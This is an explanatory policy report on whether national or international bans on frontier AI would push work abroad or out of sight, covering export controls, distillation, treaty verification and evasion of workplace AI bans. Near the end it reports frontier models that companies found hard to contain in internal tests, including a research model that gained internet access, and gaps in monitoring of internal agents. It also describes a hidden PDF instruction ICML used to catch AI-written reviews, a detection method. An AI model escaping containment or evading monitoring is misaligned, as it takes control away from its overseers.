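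Washington has been moving to restrict remote access to chips. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to treat such access as an export. By early November Chinese companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared that a scandal at Nvidia would bring tighter rules, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026). Later that month Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reported that a new American restriction on both exports and remote access had put Malaysian data centres with Chinese customers at risk. Malaysia had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud computing investment in the first nine months of the year.

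A developer facing an American ban could try the reverse and rent a cluster in Johor. S. 5493 would still bind a US company that did this, but perhaps not a new foreign company that hired the same engineers. Renting leaves the work somewhat visible. Tan noted that American intelligence agencies may be able to learn about Chinese developers from US cloud providers, and they would lose that information if the developers switched to Chinese chips at home.

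### Training on American models' outputs

A developer with too few chips can save compute by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Anthropic's leading model. According to Caijing, he also said that Moonshot had trained its own model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand to get round the export rules. China's foreign ministry replied the next day that the country's AI came from self-reliance and openness to cooperation, and objected to politicising technology. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of industrial-scale distillation.

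The accusations came from a government with an interest in the matter, but there is independent evidence of the practice. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its reporters found Chinese organisations using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for the chips they could not buy. How much this helps is less clear. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is common elsewhere and not in itself illegal.

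Distillation weakens export controls, because it lets a follower get more capability from the same chips. Under a ban, if American companies stopped improving their models but kept selling access to them, Chinese laboratories could keep learning from those models and would probably catch up quickly. Kimi K3 already came close to the best closed American models in several evaluations, and beat some of them. Once Chinese laboratories caught up, they would have nothing left to copy, as in Gan's scenario, and progress would depend on China's own research and its smaller supply of chips. The United States would therefore lose much of its lead even in a short pause, but it is unclear whether China could keep advancing during a long one.

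### Local moratoria on data centres

Some American localities have already stopped data-centre construction. Denver's mayor announced a moratorium in February 2026, which Sanders welcomed in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*. By late March, dozens of cities and counties and about a dozen states were considering pauses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The Washington Examiner opinion article *America’s AI doomers are doing Beijing’s work* cited a count by Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data center projects. It found that local opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of projects over two years. The article treated this as helping China, but the total combines cancelled projects with late ones and does not show that any moved to another country. The Carnegie Endowment says the largest American technology companies will spend about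 $670 billion on computing clusters this year. The blocked and delayed projects average $32 billion a year, a fairly small amount at about 5% of that spending.

The record for the most powerful single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the three largest sites are all in the United States. Local opposition has not driven the biggest projects out of the country. A developer turned away by one county will probably look for another with enough spare power, perhaps in the next state. A federal moratorium would remove that option, so developers' response to local opposition is weak evidence of whether they would go abroad.

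### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is the best-measured case of a large computing industry that a major country suddenly banned. Miners run specialised machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and about every ten minutes one miner wins a fixed payment in new bitcoins. In May 2021 China's State Council announced a crackdown, and over the next few weeks provincial governments shut mines down.

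The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, estimated each country's share of the network's total computing power.

| Country | April 2021, before the ban | August 2021, just after | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The zero is almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge researchers got their data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their machines and share the payments. Only some pools took part, and the researchers located the pools' members by their internet addresses. A miner in Sichuan who connected through a server in another country would appear to be in that country. Cambridge warned that its figures for Germany and Ireland were probably too high for this reason. In September 2021 China's share jumped from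 zero to 22% in a month, much too fast for anyone to have rebuilt an industry. The researchers concluded that many miners had probably never stopped, and had hidden behind foreign servers until they felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. Some may still have been hiding in January, so 21% could be an underestimate.

The ban initially cut the network's total computing power, which fell by 38% in June. That was nearly China's whole share, so most Chinese machines must have been switched off, at least for a while. But miners elsewhere expanded, and many Chinese owners shipped their machines abroad. By about the turn of the year, the network was as powerful as it had been before the crackdown, and China's share of it had roughly halved. In the break-even test, L for the whole world was close to 1 within eight months. Some of the movement might have happened without the ban, since China's share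 had already fallen from about 76% in September 2019 to 46% before it.

Leakage was this high partly because bitcoin miners share a fixed number of new coins, however many machines are running. When Chinese miners switched off, the remaining miners earned more and had a reason to buy more machines. AI developers don't share a fixed reward like this, although customers who lost an American supplier would look for another.

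The machines are also very different. A mining machine is about the size of a shoebox and needs only electricity and a modest internet connection to work alone, so a few dozen in a shed beside a small hydroelectric dam can make money. Training a frontier model usually takes many thousands of chips with very fast links between them. China let the mining machines leave, whereas an American government that banned frontier AI could forbid the export of chips. The bitcoin ban is therefore a poor guide to the largest training runs, but it is a good guide to AI work that needs few chips, such as adapting a published model, and suggests that a lot of that work would continue at home as well as abroad.

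### Chips, coalitions and belief

Supporters of a ban reply first that very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main producer, will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei mainly lacks high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China will make for it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

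This reply works for a national ban as long as the government withholds the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A US ban that relies on withholding chips also needs some help from other countries, because Taiwan makes most of the processors and South Korea makes much of the memory.

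The American bills include export controls. Section 4 of the U.S. Senate data-centre bill would forbid sending computing hardware to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands at home, if the hardware is for AI data centres or for training or running AI at scale. Those laws would have to cover government approval of AI products, protection against job losses, shared profits and union labour on construction sites, among other things. Probably no country has all of them, so the rule would cut off Sweden and India as well as China. This counters the prediction that American investors would build their data centres abroad instead.

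It would also anger the countries whose cooperation the United States would need. China answered an expansion of American export controls in 2025 by restricting rare earths, and Tan pointed out that China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry depends on. He added that strict controls could push data centres in South-East Asia towards Chinese chips, and that Washington can impose cloud controls only once, so using them too early could give up leverage it might need later. Export controls also would not remove the chips already abroad. China's existing stock has nearly twice the capacity of Colossus 2, although it is spread among many owners and a government would have to pool it. Under a national ban, export controls could keep most frontier training from relocating for some years, but they could not stop China from continuing with the chips it has.

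A coalition of the United States and China, as in the MIRI draft, would be far stronger. Together they have received about 82% of the AI compute added since 2022, and most of the rest runs on chips that American companies design. As with carbon pricing, the more of the field a ban covers, the fewer places are left for displaced work. A country outside the coalition would need hundreds of megawatts of power to host frontier AI, and a very large number of chips from suppliers inside the coalition. Critics sometimes compare such a country to a tax haven, which can profit by staying out of an agreement, but a tax haven needs little infrastructure. The comparison would be closer if training became much cheaper, and the difference doesn't help a country that bans AI alone. Coalition members that cheat in secret are a separate problem.

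The last reply is that a state that understood the danger would not want to take on the work. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, says that building it would be suicide for any government. Its writers suspect that people who expect states to defect are imagining a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of extinction. They agree that those odds might tempt a reckless state, but they think the real odds are far worse. If some government still disagreed, they would want the major powers to make clear that they would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival, and to use force if necessary.

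This reply depends on governments believing that the danger is real, and at present they don't appear to. Trump, for example, spoke to the United Nations about winning at superintelligence, as if it were a prize. A national ban might persuade other governments of the danger, but they could just as easily see it as a chance to get ahead. A treaty would be better evidence of shared belief, because a state that accepts inspections gives something up.

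Some heads of leading laboratories seem to be waiting for such evidence. The data-centre bill quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too. It also quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as favouring an attempt to slow down on much the same condition. An American ban could assure them that their domestic competitors had paused, but not that Moonshot or Alibaba had.

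## Could the work continue where outsiders cannot see it?

A laboratory or government that pauses because its rivals have promised to pause needs a way to check that they did. Covert projects, exempt military programmes and internal deployment are three of the routes out of a ban that would make this difficult. Satellites and chip registers are useful mainly against covert projects. Everyone may know that an exempt programme or an in-house model exists, but nobody outside can examine it.

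### How MIRI's draft treaty would expose a covert project

MIRI's draft treaty contains one of the most detailed schemes for catching a covert project. Scher and colleagues based it on chips because software is easy to copy and hard to trace, while few companies can make advanced chips. The most advanced chips all depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

Members of the scheme would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers can also improve an old model by training it further, so the draft caps such training at 10²³ FLOP.

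These limits are strict. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an AI agreement, two of which would set the prohibition at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit.

Within 120 days, each member would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move those clusters into declared sites. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and members would update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had certified their destruction. Inspectors would track new chips from the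 factory onwards.

Inspectors at the declared sites would check how the operators used the chips. They would have cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and they could rerun a declared job to see whether it gave the same result. If they could not verify what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

These measures cover chips that governments declare. To find undeclared ones, the draft relies on national intelligence agencies and informants. Members would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote sensing, or to conceal sites from them. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, with access to everything the treaty's technical body learned. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, their families could claim asylum with them, and confidentiality agreements could not stop them from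 reporting. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), the draft's lead author, Aaron Scher, later suggested paying them as well, modelled on the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

If the evidence pointed to a particular site, a member could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

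However, this step has a serious weakness, because the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The treaty's executive council would have to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, and at first those two countries would be its only members. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty gives a suspected state no right of refusal (although no member has ever requested a challenge inspection under it). Under the MIRI draft, a country that blocked an inspection would at least arouse suspicion, and the others could respond with sanctions. As a last resort, if they had credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, they could sabotage or attack the project.

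Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, under their proposed treaty, registering chips may not give enough assurance if a government undermines its own registration effort. They think intelligence agencies would probably notice a large project with many researchers and chips, but they are less sure about a handful of researchers using ordinary hardware. They also expect that checking whether an existing model is doing forbidden research will be much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. They suggest that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

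### How small a site can outsiders find?

Most published estimates concern how large a site must be for outsiders to find it, not how likely they are to find a particular project. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, concluded that outsiders could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. A site that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusual cooling equipment that analysts can recognise in satellite images. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents if it tried, although they thought the largest would be difficult to conceal.

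The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study of satellite images. Its classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but they don't publish their results.

The less compute a dangerous model needs, the more a small hidden site matters. Scher and colleagues calculated that 16 H100s running efficiently would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Scaling up their figures gives the times in this table.

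| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Could outsiders find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No need, as the draft permits it | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | Rarely | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless someone hides it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Very probably | 3 hours | 4 months |

If 10²⁴ FLOP were enough to train a dangerous model, a covert project could use a site too small for inspectors to find reliably. The project would need several years or an enormous site if training took 10²⁷ FLOP. MIRI chose the lower limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous.

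Ownership records can also help. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, although its public catalogue of data centres covers only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, presumably including some that smugglers took to China. A hidden cluster could therefore have at most roughly a million chips, nearly as many as Colossus 2 has.

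*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that investigators could also question the companies that supply data centres with their other specialised parts, but says that a well-hidden site with strong security would be hard to find by most methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources, such as spies, whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible and ready in less than a year.

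Several weak methods can add up to a good chance of detection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that satellites, supply records and informants each have an independent 10% chance per year of exposing a project. The project would have a 27% chance of exposure in its first year, 47% within two years and 79% within five. If each method had a 30% chance, the combined chance would be 66% in the first year and 88% within two. In practice the combined chance would be lower, because a government that can hide a building from satellites can probably also keep its staff quiet. And if the project needs only a year or two, it may finish before it is exposed, even if exposure within five years is likely.

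### Why research is harder to watch than chips

A covert project doesn't need many chips if it has good enough algorithms. Joe Carlsmith (2026) argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that governments would find it much harder to restrain research on algorithms than access to compute, because the research is harder to monitor and prevent. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, and he broadly favours building the capacity to slow AI down. He worries that as algorithms improve, whatever compute has escaped a ban becomes more and more powerful. This could limit how long a halt lasts, especially between countries that don't trust each other.

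Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. A hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could then train it in 12 days instead of 32 years. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress.

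This is why MIRI wants to ban the research as well. Its draft covers work on training methods and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. An international body would decide which of this research may continue under supervision and which is banned outright. Medical AI, robotics for specific tasks and other specialised applications would stay legal.

It isn't obvious how anyone would enforce the ban on research. Scher (2026) cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, so about half of those innovations could have come from clusters that the chip register would not list.

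Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most important innovations bring their full benefit only at scale. A covert team would therefore eventually need a bigger and more visible cluster. If it tried to use a declared one, inspectors who reviewed the training code might notice an unfamiliar method. Governments could also interview the people capable of advancing the frontier and keep track of where they work, since Scher thinks there are tens of thousands of them at most.

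Supporters also expect most researchers to obey the law. *Why a research ban?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that some people might start an underground network to share results. But it predicts that making it illegal to publish new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. Scher is less optimistic and guesses that 1–10% of today's effort would continue, though he calls the figure speculative. One estimate counts people and the other counts effort, but they differ by at least a factor of ten, which suggests that nobody knows how much work would continue.

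If progress slowed in proportion to Scher's estimate, the fall from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP would take at least 60 years. Progress would probably be faster than that, because the people who carried on would include the most committed and perhaps a few of the most able.

Automation could considerably weaken the case for optimism. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty comes into force. A covert project would then need chips but hardly any experts, leaving few people to interview and few potential whistleblowers. He concluded that secret data centres are the hardest problem for any research ban, and he remains uncertain how easy such a ban would be to verify.

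### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union ran the largest known covert programme in breach of an arms control treaty. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and was an official custodian of the treaty, along with the United States and Britain. By the time the convention came into force in March 1975, the Soviet leadership had set up Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medical products but whose main purpose was to develop biological weapons.

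Ken Alibek, a doctor who became Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that about 60,000 people across the country worked on biological weapons at the programme's peak in the 1980s, roughly half of them at Biopreparat. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war had broken out. Historians have questioned some of Alibek's claims, but not that the programme was enormous.

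The Soviet biological weapons program came close to exposure in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government asked for an explanation the following year, but the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and gave other members no right to visit the city. Members could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, thought for years that the meat story was plausible. He could test it only after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team traced where the victims had been and reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

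Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the programme when he defected to Britain during a trip to France in October 1989. He described an effort far larger than Western intelligence agencies had suspected. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the treaty for more than 14 years. Britain and the United States protested in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Soviet officials denied everything and restricted what the experts could see, but the experts left convinced that the programme was offensive.

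President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. Russia then agreed to further visits but never opened its military biological laboratories, so outsiders still cannot be certain that all the work stopped.

Without inspections, the United States also could not prove that it had complied. Soviet officials told their scientists that the Americans had a secret programme too. Alibek believed this until December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of one. He emigrated to the United States the next year and told its government what he knew.

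Inspections might not have changed what the Soviet leadership wanted, but other countries could have demanded access to the Sverdlovsk laboratory in 1979, and a refusal would have been evidence in itself. In 1993, North Korea refused to let nuclear inspectors look for signs of undeclared plutonium production, and within weeks it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors did not stop North Korea from building a bomb, but governments knew about the problem 13 years before its first nuclear test. MIRI's draft would provide inspectors, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacked. But in a dispute between the United States and China, the accused country would still have a veto over inspections, much as the Soviet Union did.

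Large AI training runs should be easier to detect than Biopreparat was, because a leading AI data centre uses as much electricity as a city, while a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory. Forbidden research on algorithms is more like the Soviet case, because it closely resembles legitimate work and leaves few physical traces. Biopreparat kept its main secret for more than 14 years despite having tens of thousands of potential informants. Pasechnik and his colleagues had no safe way to report what they knew. The protections in MIRI's draft are meant to change that, but, worryingly, a largely automated AI project might have only a few dozen people who could use them.

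### Military exemptions

Some secret work could be legal, as in Bostrom's warning about a pause that exempts national security. As far as outsiders know, armed forces now buy most of their frontier AI from companies. If a ban stopped those companies but exempted the military, it would have a strong reason to hire their engineers and take over their chips. Independent researchers who test commercial models today would lose access to the most advanced ones. Employees who complained in public could face prosecution for revealing secrets. But a military programme might guard its models better against theft, and it would have far fewer users than a public chatbot.

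Sanders and Casar have not advertised any exemption for the armed forces or intelligence agencies in S. 5493, which they describe as covering any person or entity under US law. But that wording may not cover the federal government. American courts generally presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless the text shows otherwise, and the Supreme Court applied that presumption in a 2019 patent case involving the Postal Service. "Entity" might be broad enough to cover the Pentagon, but a clause that named federal agencies would be much safer. Even then, the administration that ran a secret programme would also be in charge of prosecuting it. The data-centre moratorium would leave existing sites in operation, and the armed forces could rent some of them, so they would have little need for an exemption from it.

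MIRI's draft treaty binds governments as well as companies, so it contains no formal military exemption. But it allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues explain that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, many of which have nothing to do with AI. They admit that different rules for different sites might make the treaty look unfair. The lighter checks would also apply where a government could most easily hide a project. More ambitious rules may not be achievable, since the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that detailed rules on AI in weapons face severe political barriers.

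Nuclear testing is a discouraging precedent. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, negotiations for a complete test ban failed, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections. The nuclear powers then carried out well over a thousand tests underground. In the break-even test, L was high, but k was low for at least one kind of harm, because underground tests released far less radioactive fallout. The nuclear powers still continued to develop new warheads. Moving AI into military laboratories would have no obvious benefit comparable to the reduction in fallout, except perhaps better security.

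### Models that companies keep for themselves

Unlike S. 5493, a law that restricted only the release of new models would still let companies use them internally, for instance to help design the next models.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were already debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Many no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem fixable, while others said training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

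Anthropic's point is strong. Keeping a model internal prevents strangers from misusing it, but a model that its own developer cannot control may be more dangerous inside the company, where it could have access to source code, large numbers of chips and the systems meant to monitor it. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September after a research model, which the public could not use, gained limited access to the internet. Internal use may also speed up the development of the next model. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this, because companies don't have to disclose most data on their internal AI research. The lack of disclosure is also relevant to the policies for automated research proposed by IFP, an American think tank.

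People who want to slow AI down disagree about whether such models should exist at all. In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best strategy is to develop highly capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, when developers have the most to learn from the finished system. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains such a system, because once one exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which would require more invasive monitoring. Bostrom's approach could teach researchers a great deal about a model's risks if the company can contain it reliably. The employees' accounts in Axios are evidence against reliable containment.

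Outside assessors can make internal work more visible. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI systems. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

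These arrangements have already produced some useful criticism. In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI could presumably have kept them secret by refusing METR access.

Comparing AI assessors to bank examiners still overstates the assessors' power, because examiners have legal powers and banks cannot refuse them. Scher (2026) offers a different model for auditors at AI companies, the resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. These inspectors also have legal powers, and the plants cannot refuse them. AI assessors work under agreements with the companies they assess. A company that found something alarming in an internal model could ask for a delay or decline to renew the agreement, and a law that covered only releases would not prevent it.

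## When AI is forbidden in a task, how does the task get done, and who can check it?

Employers, conferences, city councils and the Italian government have forbidden people to use AI for particular tasks. Researchers and journalists have recorded cases where people kept using AI in secret or asked an organisation without a ban to do the work. Many others presumably obeyed and did the work by hand, which raises the question of whether anyone could check it afterwards.

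These cases are weak evidence about whether a ban on building frontier AI would fail. An employee can get round a workplace rule with a phone, whereas a developer needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model. The employee also risks a reprimand or dismissal, not 20 years in prison. The cases are more relevant to laws that would take away AI systems people already use, and to the claim that forbidden work leaves fewer records.

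### Workers who use AI against the rules

The best survey of forbidden AI use at work comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. The survey asked how often people had done certain things at work, including using AI in ways that contravene policies and uploading company information to a public AI tool.

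Among workers whose employer had banned generative AI, 67% admitted to this kind of behaviour, compared with 56% where the employer had a policy guiding AI use and 33% where it had no policy. Gillespie and colleagues took this as a sign that outright bans may be ineffective.

However, the comparison is weaker than it looks. The published percentages count everyone who did not answer "never", so someone who broke the rules once counts as much as someone who breaks them every day. A ban also turns every use of AI into a violation, including uses that would be allowed elsewhere. Employers with sensitive data or a history of misuse may be more likely to impose a ban.

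The percentages also seem to cover only workers who use AI, which leaves out anyone the ban stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of a company's 1,000 employees use AI when there is no policy, and only 200 use it under a ban. At the survey's rates, 198 people would misuse AI without a policy and 134 would under the ban, a drop of about a third, even though the share of AI users who misuse it would double.

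Some evidence suggests that bans do stop people. In the same survey, 27% of workers never intentionally used AI at work, and 14% of those said one reason was that AI tools were not approved or allowed. That is about 4% of all workers, when only 6% reported a ban on generative AI. The two groups may not overlap much, because a tool can lack approval without being formally banned. But *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), based on a survey of 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, found that employers' restrictions often hindered people who thought ChatGPT would make them more productive.

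Other surveys asked what people would do, which is less reliable than asking what they have done. In a survey by the consultancy BCG (2025), 54% said they would use AI tools even without authorisation. Security Magazine reported that 28% of American graduates in desk jobs who already used AI for work said they would use it "even if it were banned". The wording may explain part of the difference, since employees can see an unauthorised tool as one their employer has not yet approved.

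The highest figure comes from a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees for the careers website Resume Now. According to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*, 76% had used AI tools they found on their own. But 41% said their employer had given them no tools, training or guidance, so probably many of them were not breaking any rule.

A ban would now disrupt more people than it would have when ChatGPT was new. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reported that about 55% of American workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 common tasks. An employer that banned AI today would often be asking most of its staff to stop doing something they already do.

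When a worker secretly uses a chatbot on a personal account, the record of the conversation sits on the provider's servers, and an employer that doesn't know about the conversation has no reason to ask for it. An employer that lifts a ban without providing a tool that keeps logs may learn little more than it did before. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of workers who used AI at work used free public tools and only 42% used tools from their employer, with some using both. More than half had hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own. Among the American desk workers, only 22% said their employer actively monitored how they used AI.

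### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block late that month, after OpenAI had responded to them. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the sudden block to study what happens when people lose access to an AI tool. They measured the work of software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with every change recorded automatically.

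Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared more than 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France. It found that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the block and then recovered. That figure covers only releases of finished software by developers who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of these developers released something on an average day, and the block reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly, and developers who listed no organisation showed no clear effect.

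Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which uses data on more than 36,000 developers and adds Spain to the comparison. They measured how activity in Italy changed between the four working days before the block and the four after it, then subtracted the change in the other three countries. This removes the effect of anything common to all four countries, such as the approach of Easter.

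Kreitmeir and Raschky no longer found a significant fall in overall output. Italian developers did become less likely to close issues (bug reports or requests for changes). The chance that a developer closed one on a given day fell by about 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%. Less experienced developers did better during the block. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices code with faults they could not recognise. AI models write much better code now, so novices would probably lose more from a block today.

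A second study of the same block, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week. The two results are hard to reconcile, except by the different ways the researchers measured productivity. Together they suggest a modest short-term loss at most, and the block ended too soon for anyone to measure a long-term loss.

The evidence that people evaded Italy's ChatGPT block is more relevant to displacement. People in Italy could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries that had followed a similar trend before the block. Google's index of searches about VPNs was 52 points higher in Italy than this comparison predicted on the first working day of the block, and it averaged 21 points higher over the week.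 About 9% more people used Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to an anonymous network and are hard for firewalls to detect.

These figures don't show how many people got back into ChatGPT, because not everyone who searches for a VPN uses one. Developers also had less need to evade the block because they could still use other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot.

Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices, so people probably evaded the block mainly at home on their own machines. If so, the block moved some use of ChatGPT from office computers, where an employer could have recorded it, to personal computers, where the employer could not. GitHub still recorded every change to the code, whether a person had written it alone or with a chatbot's help. A ban on an AI tool may therefore hide how people did the work while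 leaving a good record of the work itself.

### Reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

Surveys depend on people admitting they broke a rule. The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set a trap instead. Researchers who submit papers often have to review other people's, and the organisers offered reviewers two sets of rules. Policy A banned language models "in any stage of reviewing", according to ICML's *LLM Policy*. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. The organisers assigned Policy A only to people who had chosen it or had said they would accept either.

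According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the trap was an instruction that the organisers put in the PDF of every paper, invisible to human readers. It told any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. They checked every suspicious review by hand, and estimated the chance that they had wrongly flagged even one at 0.01%.

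The organisers caught 506 reviewers who had used AI in 795 reviews after agreeing not to. Of these reviewers, 51 had used it in more than half of their reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, from 398 of the 506 reviewers.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all the reviews the conference received. But that total includes reviews under Policy B, so the rate among people who had agreed to the ban must have been higher. If half of all reviews fell under Policy A, for example, the rate would have been about 2%.

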